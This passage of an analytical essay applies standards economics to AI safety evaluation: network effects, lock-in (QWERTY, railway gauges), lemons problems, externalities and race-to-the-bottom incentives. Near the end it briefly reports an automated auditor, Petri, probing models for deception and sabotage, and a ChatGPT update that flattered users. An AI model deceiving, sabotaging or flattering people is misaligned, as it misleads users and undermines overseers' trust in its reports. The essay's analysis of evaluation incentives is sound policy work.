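The more testers use shared software such as Inspect, the more worthwhile it is to write tasks for it, and more tasks attract more testers. But while households couldn't easily convert a Betamax tape to VHS, programmers can often rewrite a test for different software. Farrell and Simcoe call this kind of solution a converter. It lets people keep the system they prefer and still use material made for another, usually with some loss of quality. Converters reduce the pressure to settle on one piece of software, although having one is still convenient.

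A test score becomes more useful as more systems take the same test, just as a telephone becomes more useful as more people have one. The resulting pressure to use the same test helped spread the programming test SWE-bench Verified. But developers converged much less on the test's settings, which few customers checked, than on its name, which customers could easily see.

Converters can't fix this problem because nobody can calculate a model's score under a high token cap from its score under a low one. Someone has to rerun the test.

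Keeping scores comparable also makes an evaluator's methods harder to change as results accumulate. An evaluator that raises its token cap, for example, must retest the older models or start a new series, and retesting may be impossible if a developer has withdrawn those models.

Evaluators who have learned one protocol can work for any developer that uses it, while a developer with an unusual protocol must train its evaluators or wait for them to learn it. This favors convergence, but evaluation organizations also have a reason to differ, as internet providers did in 1997. If METR and Apollo Research offered identical tests, developers could choose between them on price.

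A report that many customers accept probably has the strongest network effect, because it saves everyone work. Suppose 50 large customers each send a developer their own safety questionnaire, and each questionnaire takes 40 hours to answer. The developer spends 2,000 hours on mostly repetitive paperwork. If all 50 accepted one audit report instead, the developer would gladly pay for it, and the customers would save the time they spend writing questions and reading answers.

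But the developer doesn't want to pay for the audit until customers accept it, and customers have little reason to accept a kind of report that no developer has. Farrell and Saloner describe this waiting problem. One very large customer could solve it by promising to accept the report, much as Warner solved it for Blu-ray by choosing that format. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of Walmart, which committed to one specification for the radio tags used to track goods and so helped standardize them.

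### Using several protocols at once

The main obstacle to tipping is that a developer can use several incompatible standards at once, which economists call multi-homing. A household that owned both a VHS and a Betamax recorder could rent any tape in the shop, and wouldn't have cared much which format won. Most shops likewise accept several kinds of payment card, so a shopper can carry whichever is convenient.

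Farrell and Simcoe cite the economist Thomas Eisenmann's prediction that a single company's platform will dominate a market when network effects are strong compared with the demand for variety, multi-homing is costly, and creating a new platform is expensive. The video recorder met all three conditions, but most AI evaluations meet the first only in part and barely meet the other two.

Automated tests are cheap for a company that trains frontier models, so a developer that wanted results from three test suites could buy all three. Setting them up would take some staff time, but the developer wouldn't have to abandon one protocol to try another.

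Developers already use more than one evaluator for the same model. OpenAI, AISI and Apollo all tested GPT-5.5, for example. A new evaluator can therefore enter the market without persuading developers to leave an existing one, and an established evaluator can keep its clients without becoming the industry standard.

Multi-homing, or testing a model under more than one protocol, is useful when the protocols catch different dangers. A market that hasn't settled on one standard could be better than one that has, provided that developers publish all the results and act on the worst.

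Full audits are much harder to duplicate. Even at the lowest level that Brundage and colleagues propose, three audits would cost roughly $900,000 to $1.8 million. A large developer can afford that, but each auditor also wants interviews with the same busy staff, access to the same confidential records, and time before the model's release. Three two-month audits would take half a year if done one after another, and would place heavy demands on staff if done at the same time. Auditors are therefore more likely than developers of automated tests to converge on a common approach, or at least to accept parts of each other's work.

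Multi-homing can end suddenly if an important participant abandons it. Warner supported both disc formats until it decided that doing so was hurting the whole market. Similarly, a major developer might announce that it will accept only one kind of audit, or a large group of customers might accept only one kind of report. Either decision could tip the market quickly, even if developers' ordinary testing remained as varied as before.

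### Which parts should converge

If network effects are the main force, the industry should converge first on software, file formats for tasks and results, report layouts, and definitions of common terms, because these save work when others use them too. Converters may allow several kinds of software to survive, but these will probably become easier to use together. Audit reports should also converge once enough large customers say which ones they will accept.

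Convergence is harder for test settings. Customers would benefit if every developer used the same number of attempts and token cap, but they can reward developers for doing so only if they notice when settings differ. A reporting template that showed these settings next to the score would strengthen the network effect by letting customers see immediately when two scores were not comparable. SWE-bench Verified suggests that a shared test name won't achieve this by itself.

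Evaluation tasks will probably stay fairly varied, because banks and biology laboratories worry about different dangers, evaluators have to keep some questions secret, and old questions quickly become too easy for new models. A shared core of tasks might still emerge for comparison, much as universities share an entrance exam but set their own finals.

Network effects give developers little reason to agree on how much access evaluators get, how hard evaluators try to draw out a model's abilities, or what result should stop a release. A household with an unpopular video format had fewer films to rent, but a developer with an unusually lenient pass mark faces no similar disadvantage unless customers reject its reports. A developer that adopts a stricter pass mark bears the extra cost and delay whether or not its rivals follow. Developers could therefore use the same software to produce reports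 that look identical, yet still disagree about what level of danger should stop a release.

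## Whether the better standard wins

A market that settles on one standard may not settle on the best one. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur built a simple model of how network effects can cause this. He showed that chance events can put an economy on a path that is hard to change with ordinary taxes and subsidies and may not be efficient.

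### Arthur's model

Suppose that users arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes a permanent choice between two standards, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. A user gets a payoff of 10 from the preferred standard or 6 from the other, plus 0.5 for every earlier user who chose the same standard.

At first everyone follows their own taste. If the first user picks A, a second user who prefers B still picks B, because they would get 10 from B and only 6.5 from A. A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, like the lead of heads over tails in a series of coin tosses.

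Sooner or later, one standard gets far enough ahead to win over people who prefer the other. When A has 20 users and B has 11, a newcomer who prefers B would get 6 + 0.5 × 20 = 16 from A, but only 10 + 0.5 × 11 = 15.5 from B. With *a* users of A and *b* users of B, this newcomer chooses A when 6 + 0.5*a* > 10 + 0.5*b*, or *a* − *b* > 8. From then on every newcomer chooses A, and its lead can only grow. Economists call this lock-in: users stay with a standard because they would lose too much by leaving it, even if a better one exists.

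If users follow their own taste when there is a tie, a standard locks in once it leads by nine users, which takes 81 arrivals on average. Each standard starts with an even chance of winning. But if the first three users all prefer A, its chance rises to two-thirds, and those three may have been first only because their old equipment broke sooner.

Accidents matter less when one standard is clearly more popular. The general formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement of the model, implies that if 60% of users prefer B, A wins about 2.5% of the time. If each earlier user added 2 to the payoff instead of 0.5, a lead of three users would be enough for lock-in, and A would win about 23% of the time. A stronger network effect gives the less popular standard a better chance because lock-in happens after fewer users have chosen.

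Late intervention is expensive. A subsidy of just over 0.5 would persuade a newcomer who prefers B to choose it when A leads by nine, but it would take more than 11 when A leads by 30.

So far neither standard has been better for everyone. Arthur also considered a case in which all users have the same tastes and one standard is better in the long run. The economic historian Douglas Puffert reproduces the payoffs in his survey *Path Dependence*:

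| Earlier users of the standard | 0 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first user takes A, because it is worth 10 to them and B is worth only 4. This makes A slightly more attractive to the second user, who also takes it, and so on. Nobody ever tries B, although if each had 90 users, B would be worth 31 to the next user and A only 19.

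The model is heavily simplified. In it, users can't wait, don't look ahead and gain nothing from later adopters, and nobody owns or promotes either standard. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur 1983), also notes that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of wider use eventually level off. The benefits may level off for some AI tests, since a customer gains a lot when a second or third system takes the same test but probably much less when a fortieth does.

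### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous candidate for a bad standard that won. According to David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the layout began when Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his early typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming. Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, but by the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Some later typewriters had no metal arms to jam, so they didn't need the layout. The home row of their "Ideal" keyboard was DHIATENSOR, ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

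Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its first teachers taught it on QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew them, and typists learned QWERTY because offices used it. Rival manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists couldn't easily change their habits. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without metal arms began to offer QWERTY as well.

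David concluded that competition had led to "standardization on the wrong system". His evidence came largely from comparisons with a rival layout that August Dvorak had patented in 1932. David wrote that in US Navy experiments during the 1940s, typists who switched to Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days of returning to full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article in Reason, summarizes their case and describes how they searched several major libraries for the Navy study before finding a copy at the headquarters of Dvorak International, in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse.

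The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists took extra training on QWERTY and gained 28% from a start of 29 words a minute. But the study measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. The QWERTY typists had already improved by the fourth test, and Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests cut their measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who had a financial interest in the keyboard, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

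Liebowitz and Margolis preferred a 1956 study by Earle Strong for the General Services Administration, a US government agency. Ten typists took more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speeds on Dvorak. Strong then gave them further training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out relevant facts about Strong, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. In any case, Strong's 20 typists and the other study's 32 were too few to settle a difference of a few percent.

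The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a mistake. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three kinds of lock-in. The first is harmless, as when a person who happens to part their hair on the left does so for life. In the second, people regret a choice but had no way of knowing it was wrong. The third is remediable, meaning that people could have known about a better choice and made it at a cost smaller than the benefit, but didn't. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that only remediable lock-in shows that a market has failed, and that it should be rare because somebody can usually profit by fixing it.

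A company that owned B in the table above could do this, much as the owner of a video format can sell its first players at a loss. It could pay the first user slightly more than 6 to choose B, and pay each later user less. Once B had 20 users, it would be worth 10 and could compete without subsidies. The subsidies would total only about 63, but the owner would have to know in advance how good B will become.

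David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that his main point had been that a market can have several stable outcomes and that past events can select one of them. The keyboard's efficiency was secondary. He also argued that the burden of proof lay with his critics, because where network effects are strong, standard economic theory gives no reason to presume that the market chose the best option. He considered it circular to argue that QWERTY must be good enough because companies would otherwise have replaced it. A full accounting would also include what people had spent over the years working around a bad choice, even if switching no longer made sense.

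The claim that switching to Dvorak's keyboard recovers the cost of retraining in ten days has not held up. Puffert accepts that the cost of switching outweighs the benefit, but he cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at 6% at most. David's account of how QWERTY won has held up better. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other keyboards, but Puffert points out that they didn't show that any manufacturer did so while QWERTY was taking over.

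Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, blame David's article for cementing misconceptions about the keyboard. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes 2009 laboratory experiments in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. These results are good evidence that people can often coordinate on a better product when they can tell which one it is, but they are less reassuring about safety tests, whose quality is much harder to judge.

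Britain's small coal wagons are a stronger example of expensive lock-in. Puffert cites research by Peter Scott, who estimated that modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But mines and other private owners held many of the old wagons, and the law made railways either carry them at set rates or pay heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the wagons were replaced. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalized the coal and railway industries after the Second World War. Another historian, Va Nee Van Vleck, defended them as convenient for small deliveries, although Scott found that few customers benefited.

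### Railway gauges

A railway's gauge is the distance between its rails. George Stephenson, the British engineer, had worked with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches on coal tramways near Newcastle, and he kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Over half the world's railways now use Stephenson's gauge, although Puffert reports that many engineers would choose a wider one if they could start again.

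Railways converged on common track gauges by region. A new line nearly always copied the gauge of the line it connected to, so each early choice spread until it met a different one. Puffert (2000), in *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830–1890*, counted nine regions with their own common gauge by the 1860s. According to *Track Gauges*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, some companies deliberately used different gauges to keep rivals off their networks. Puffert (2001), in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, used a computer simulation and found that chance events, reinforced by the benefits of matching neighboring lines, determined both which gauge a region adopted and how far that gauge spread.

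As long-distance traffic grew, changes of gauge between regions became expensive, and North American railways moved fairly quickly to Stephenson's gauge. According to Azizi Search's *Standard gauge*, railways in the southern United States converted all their 5-foot track to 4 feet 9 inches, almost Stephenson's gauge, over two days beginning on May 31, 1886.

By the time a common gauge became valuable, other countries had built so much track that conversion cost more than it seemed worth. Puffert gives an estimate of $5 billion for conversion in Spain, and notes that Australia and Argentina each kept three regional gauges.

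AI evaluation could develop in the same patchy way. Banks might agree on one protocol, hospitals on another and government departments on a third. Each choice could be sensible on its own, but a developer selling one system to all three groups would face three different protocols. Switching to a common protocol would be easiest early, before each group had trained its staff and built up years of results, but that is also when people know least about which protocol works.

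### Gateways between protocols

Britain's Great Western Railway kept its wider gauge until 1892, although Parliament had prescribed Stephenson's narrower gauge for almost all new lines in 1846. Meanwhile, engineers laid some track with three rails so that trains of both gauges could use it, as Akerlof's *Railway 200* describes. Economists call such track a gateway, meaning a converter between incompatible systems. Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn developed the idea in a 1988 article on the history of electricity supply, where the rotary converter linked alternating-current and direct-current networks.

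A gateway makes an early mistake less harmful because users of the unpopular standard can still reach everyone else. For the same reason, it may help a poor standard survive.

Scores are harder to convert from one evaluation protocol to another than test questions, which are fairly easy to convert. To build a gateway between results, evaluators could run both protocols on the same models and publish the results side by side. If every model that passed the stricter protocol also passed the laxer one, a customer who required the laxer one could accept either certificate, but a customer who required the stricter one could not safely do the same. Evaluators would also have to repeat the comparison as models changed, because a result that held for ten older models might not hold for the next.

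For audits, a gateway could be a list that matches the requirements of one standard to those of another. If an audit under the first standard covered 40 of the second's 50 requirements, an auditor would need to check only the remaining ten. Linking six standards pair by pair would take 15 such lists, but linking each one to a shared set of requirements would take only six.

The danger is calling two requirements equivalent just because they have similar names. "Outside testing" might mean a week of questioning the finished product under one standard and three months with an unrestricted version under another. If a gateway treated them as equal, the weaker test would be accepted in place of the stronger one everywhere.

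### What could lock in a weak AI standard

Individual AI tests rarely stay useful long enough to become entrenched, as the QWERTY keyboard did. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all its puzzles and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test, but tests of dangerous abilities also become too easy to be useful. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, solved 96% of Anthropic's hacking challenges.

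Developers have to replace a test once it stops being useful, so a poor choice of questions may cause harm for only a year or so.

The rules for running a test remain usable after its questions become outdated. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by almost 30 points because of the setup, and a committee could replace every question in a standard without changing the rule about who chooses the setup.

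Procedures, definitions and contract language can last much longer. None of the original railway equipment is still in use, but the gauge survives because new wheels had to fit the existing track and new track had to fit the existing wheels. Replacement tests may similarly have to fit old rules. If auditors have trained for two-week reviews, developers have planned their releases around them and customers have written them into contracts, an evaluator will have trouble selling a better test that takes six weeks.

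Some early choices are nearly harmless, such as which file format evaluators use to store results, provided it can hold the necessary information. Choices that limit what evaluators can see or do are more dangerous, such as a rule that they may test only the finished product, or a low token cap that they keep so that results stay comparable.

A definition of "safe" can also lock in a weakness. Suppose a standard allows the release of any model that is no more than 10% riskier than the previous one. After ten releases, the risk could be 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6), even though every model passed. A fixed limit on risk would avoid this problem, although evaluators would find compliance harder to measure.

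The remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis expect from markets looks weaker for AI safety tests than for keyboards. A typist can time herself on two keyboards in an afternoon, but customers have no quick way to compare safety tests, so an evaluator with a better test might struggle to profit from it. As with the coal wagons, a change could be worthwhile for society and still lose money for whoever pays for it.

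On the other hand, only a handful of companies train the most capable models. They could switch standards together on an agreed date, as the Southern railways did, far more easily than millions of typists could. Developers may therefore find lock-in fairly easy to escape while the industry remains this small, but escape will be harder for the thousands of customers who copy an early standard into their contracts.

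Review dates can help by making change the default. If a standard expired after a year unless its committee renewed it, supporters of the old version would have to defend it. Scheduled reviews alone are too slow for test questions, however. With a three-year review, a test that models had solved after eight months would stay in force for another 28 months. The questions could go in a separate list that evaluators replace as soon as the best models score above, say, 90%, while the rules on access, effort and independence stay in the main document and change less often.

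Versioning means giving each edition of a standard a number and a date, so that everyone knows which rules were used to produce a result. During a changeover, evaluators could run the old and new versions on the same models for a few months, creating a gateway between them. Customers could then compare new results with old ones, and evaluators could eventually retire the old test.

A contract that requires "version 1" of a standard may keep a weak test in use for years after its developers have abandoned it. One that requires "the current version" updates automatically, but it commits the customer to whatever the committee decides next, including a weaker test. A customer could require the current version and add a minimum of its own, such as outside testing of a model without its safeguards. Later editions could then raise the requirements for that customer but not lower them past that minimum.

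## Why developers may prefer the lighter test

Buyers of an AI system can't see how good its safety test was, and much of the harm from a danger the test missed falls on people who didn't buy the system. Both problems, which videotapes and keyboards largely avoid, weaken a developer's reasons to pay for a rigorous test.

### Quality that buyers can't see

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains the effect of hidden quality with the example of used cars. An owner gradually learns whether a car is a good one or a bad one (a "lemon"). Buyers can't tell the difference, so good cars and lemons sell for the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, who keep them, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls.

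In the worst case, the whole market disappears. Suppose that used cars are worth between $0 and $20,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and that every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Ideally, every car would be sold. At a price of $20,000, all the owners are willing to sell, but the average car is worth $10,000 to its owner and so only $15,000 to a buyer. At $12,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that are willing to sell, and the average car on sale is worth $9,000 to a buyer. At any price up to $20,000, the average car on sale is worth only three-quarters of the price to a buyer, so nobody buys.

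Suppose two AI developers both describe their systems as "safety tested", although one spent $20 million on testing and the other spent $1 million. A customer who can't tell the difference will pay them the same, so the careful developer gets nothing back for the extra $19 million. In Akerlof's account, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group, because one careful seller improves the reputation of them all. The information that would distinguish the two developers exists, but developers keep much of what they learn from internal evaluations to themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

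Customers buy AI systems mainly for the work they do, so the market for these systems hasn't collapsed as Akerlof's car market does. It is more likely to thrive while customers pay very little for rigor.

Akerlof listed several remedies for hidden quality, including guarantees, licenses and brand names. Customers can retaliate against a brand that disappoints them by no longer buying it. This works well for faults that appear often. An accounting firm that catches its AI system inventing figures can switch to another within weeks, but it won't learn from ordinary use whether the system would help somebody make a virus.

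Carl Shapiro, who co-wrote *The Art of Standards Wars*, found in a separate paper on reputation that when buyers can't judge quality before they pay, a seller can profit by cutting quality until they catch on. Sellers keep quality high only if buyers pay a premium large enough that sellers won't risk losing it. Suppose a developer saves $10 million a year by running a light test. It gains $10 million if customers find out after one year and $100 million if they find out after ten. The slower customers are to learn, the larger the premium has to be, and customers learn very slowly about rare dangers.

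A minimum standard is another possible remedy. Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) studied markets such as medicine, where patients can't tell good doctors from bad ones. All doctors therefore charge the same fee, and the best ones leave for better-paid work. Suppose the doctors who remain range evenly in quality from 0 to 60, with an average of 30. Barring everyone below 20 raises the average to 40 but removes a third of the doctors. Patients will pay more for the better average, which attracts some of the doctors who had stayed away.

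According to the blog Healthcare Economist's summary of the model, a minimum standard helps most when buyers care a lot about quality, when higher prices don't drive many of them away, and when quality is cheap to provide. Michael Metzger reexamined Leland's results in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. He agreed that hidden quality generally creates a lemons problem, but found that a minimum standard may or may not improve matters, so a lemons problem alone is not enough to justify one.

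Leland also concluded that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high, which seems to contradict the worry that AI developers will set theirs too low. But a difficult medical exam benefits existing doctors by keeping competitors out. If the leading AI developers wrote a strict standard that they all had to meet, each would pay to meet it and still face the same leading rivals. They could still gain by shutting out smaller companies, but expensive paperwork would do that as well as a rigorous test.

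### Harm to outsiders

Even customers who could see exactly how rigorous a test was might pay only for their own protection, because harm to outsiders is an externality, like a car's pollution. Bengio and colleagues call this a typical market failure and give the example of AI systems that produce fake sexual images of real people. The incentive to prevent harm is weakest when the harm is spread over many people, arrives late or is hard to trace. Victims may also struggle to win compensation, because responsibility is divided among the developer of the model, the company that built a product on the model, and the user.

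A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how far a developer's choice of test could fall short. Let *d* be the rigor of a test, from 0 to 1. The test costs *kd*²/2, so each equal increase in rigor costs more than the last. *E* is the expected harm that a perfect test would prevent, assuming the developer acts on the results. The developer bears a share *s* of that harm through lawsuits, lost customers and repairs.

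The developer wants to maximize *sEd* − *kd*²/2. It keeps adding rigor until the next bit costs as much as it saves, which happens when *kd* = *sE*, or *d* = *sE*/*k*. Society counts all the harm, so its best choice is *d* = *E*/*k*. The table uses *E* = $50 million, *k* = $60 million and *s* = 0.2.

| | Developer's choice | Best choice for society |
|---|---|---|
| Rigor | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Cost of the test | $0.8 million | $20.8 million |
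| Expected harm averted | $8.3 million | $41.7 million |
| Developer's net gain | $0.8 million | −$12.5 million |
| Society's net gain | $7.5 million | $20.8 million |

The developer catches one danger in six, although catching five in six would be best for everyone together. Its choice is rational rather than careless, because the more rigorous test would cost the developer $12.5 million more than it saved.

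Making testing cheaper by halving *k* would double the developer's choice of rigor to 0.33. Raising the developer's share of the harm to half would increase rigor to 0.42. Proposals to make developers insure against catastrophes, such as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), aim to raise that share.

The share is likely to be smallest for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. A developer worth $100 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could cover at most a tenth of it.

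A developer that runs a rigorous test also has to deal with what the test finds, a burden that doesn't appear in the table. Anthropic's original safety framework, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if a model became dangerous before adequate safeguards were ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) reports the company's later view that this created a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

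Suppose acting on a perfect test's findings had an expected cost of $4 million. The best level of rigor for society would fall slightly, from 0.83 to 0.77, but the developer's choice would fall from 0.17 to 0.10. If that expected cost were $10 million, the developer would do best not to test at all, while the best level for society would be 0.67.

Competition can widen the gap. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Society loses much less than the developer does, because those customers still get an AI system.

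### A game between two developers

Developers benefit from sharing a standard, and this network effect can sometimes lead them to choose the rigorous test. Another invented example shows when this happens. Two developers each choose between a rigorous test, worth 4 to a developer, and a light test, worth 6 because it is cheaper and faster. If both choose the same test, each gains an extra *b* because customers can compare their results.

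| | Both rigorous | Both light | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak network effect (*b* = 1) | 5 each | 7 each | Rigorous 4, light 6 |
| Strong network effect (*b* = 3) | 7 each | 9 each | Rigorous 4, light 6 |
| Strong network effect, and buyers pay 3 more for verified rigor | 10 each | 9 each | Rigorous 7, light 6 |

When the network effect is weak, the light test is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival uses the rigorous test, a developer gets a payoff of 5 from the rigorous test and 6 from the light one. If the rival uses the light test, the developer gets 4 from the rigorous test and 7 from the light one.

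With a strong network effect, both outcomes are stable. When both developers use the rigorous test, neither switches, because switching alone would lower its payoff from 7 to 6. This holds only if *b* is greater than 2, the amount a developer gains from the lighter test itself. But the developers would earn 9 each with the lighter test, so they would choose it if they met to set a standard together.

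The ranking reverses if buyers can verify rigor and will pay 3 more for it. Even then, two developers already using the light test might stay with it. One that switched alone would fall from 9 to 7, so they would have to switch together.

Network effects can therefore preserve rigor that a law or demanding customers have established, but they don't create it, and they preserve a light test just as well.

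Developers may also share an interest in rigor that the table leaves out. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists' views, thought developers would want to avoid an AI version of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the backlash from the public and regulators. Suppose each developer gains 3 when its rival tests rigorously, because an accident at either company would hurt both. With the weak network effect, each would earn 8 if both tested rigorously and 7 if both used the light test. But each would still be tempted to switch to the light test, because it would earn 9 if its rival stayed rigorous. Both would therefore benefit from a rule that required them both to test rigorously.

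Anthropic similarly warns in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument also suits a company that would rather not pause, but it may still be right.

### Whether competition makes AI safer

Pessimists expect a "race to the bottom". As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it, one company cuts its safety work to release a product sooner, which strengthens its market position and pressures its rivals to do the same. A competitor's announcement can also lead a company to shorten its planned evaluations. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

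Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies have an incentive to strengthen their safeguards. When it announced the third version of its framework, Anthropic (2026) counted the spread of such policies as a success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and some companies introduced similar filters against biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that now have such frameworks.

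It is hard to know how much of this was due to competition. *Two Anthropics* (2026), an analysis of the company's business, points out that pressure from regulators could also explain why rival frameworks look alike. Outsiders can also easily see a published framework, much as they can see the name of a test, but its existence doesn't show them how hard a company looks for dangers.

Developers also move at different speeds in a race to the top. Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did. In a 2025 post titled *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called for minimum safety practices to "lift up the floor". A race may improve the best developer's work without improving the worst developer's much, and an attacker can choose which company's model to use.

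In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund explain, the company started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Now it starts from a lower level and will adopt some stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to make a significant effort to match any rival whose safeguards are more effective and cost about the same. That promise would support a race to the top once one company moved first. But if every company made the same promise, they could all wait for one another, as in Farrell and Saloner's model of excess inertia.

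Anthropic's experience also suggests that good intentions don't solve the problem of hidden quality. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But the results didn't establish that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time longer laboratory studies had finished. If a developer can't confidently interpret its own results, its customers are unlikely to be able to tell which company tested best and reward it.

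Will Rinehart gives the most optimistic account in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026). He argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies powerful incentives to build better tools for alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations to try to draw out deception, sabotage and other bad behavior. A second model then scores the results. According to Rinehart, these scores improved greatly during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as their models became more capable.

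This is evidence that competition and progress on safety can go together, but it is weaker evidence that competition caused the progress. Rinehart notes that xAI was "a different story altogether", even though it was competing in the same market. He also accepts that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable.

Customers' interests could explain both the progress and its limits. A company doesn't want an AI agent that lies to its staff or sabotages their work, so developers that reduce these faults have a better product to sell. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users so much that they complained, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. By contrast, a customer who never asks about viruses won't notice whether a model would help somebody else make one, and the few customers who want such help benefit from a missing safeguard.

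Customers sometimes reward a company for protecting other people. Axios reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company resisted the Pentagon in a dispute over military uses of its models. But that dispute was front-page news, and people could take a side without knowing anything about evaluation protocols. A decision to allow ten attempts at a hacking task instead of 100 is unlikely to affect downloads.

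### When customers pay for accidents

Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes the effects of competition when an AI provider's customers bear the losses from accidents. In the model, one provider sells access to an AI system to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer travelers' questions. If the system gives a traveler bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a fine, while the provider loses nothing directly.

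The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for travelers. More training data makes accidents rarer, but each addition helps less than the one before.

Tsoy finds that the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, which helps it take business from its rivals. Suppose there are five agencies, their services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety data halves the cost of avoidable accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply that each agency aims for about 53% more safety data than would maximize their joint profits. But competition doesn't always increase safety spending, because additional rivals also reduce each agency's profits and therefore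 its reason to invest.

The provider, by contrast, may spend too little. Its safety work benefits every agency, but it receives only the share of that benefit it can bargain for. As long as the agencies still do some safety training themselves, they make up the difference. Accidents don't become more common, but each agency pays separately for work that the provider could have done once for all of them.

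One surprising result is that if a regulator transferred part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the level of safety would stay the same, because the provider would charge higher fees. But making the provider pay for harm that nobody paid for before encourages more safety spending if training can prevent most accidents. If most accidents are unavoidable, the extra liability can reduce safety spending by making the business less profitable.

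Tsoy's results support the optimists for faults that cost customers money. But the model excludes catastrophic risks by design, and its agencies already face fines and lost reputation for accidents. It therefore doesn't cover a developer deciding how hard to look for a danger that would mostly harm strangers.

The model also assumes that regulators can enforce a minimum level of safety perfectly. Under that assumption, a minimum never reduces total safety spending as long as the provider stays in business and the agencies keep using its system. In practice, somebody has to measure each system's safety, and a company facing a minimum that is expensive to meet would have good reason to prefer an audit that overestimates how safe its system is.

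## Evaluators chosen and paid by the company they test

A developer that wants an easy safety test can look for an evaluator who already offers one. In most industries, the company being examined chooses and pays its certifier, so certifiers compete for business from the companies they are supposed to check. Some economic models predict that this competition makes certifiers more rigorous, while others predict that it makes them less so. The effect depends largely on whether buyers notice when a seller withholds results.

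### When competition reveals more

In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), the economist Alessandro Lizzeri studied a certifier that measures quality perfectly and decides in advance how much of its findings to reveal. Suppose that products are worth between $0 and $100 to buyers, spread evenly, and that only the sellers know what each product is worth. Buyers assume that any product without a certificate is worthless. A certifier with no rivals can then charge every seller just under $50 for a certificate that reveals nothing. Buyers pay $50 for a certified product because that is the average value. Sellers accept the fee because they would rather keep a few cents than get nothing.

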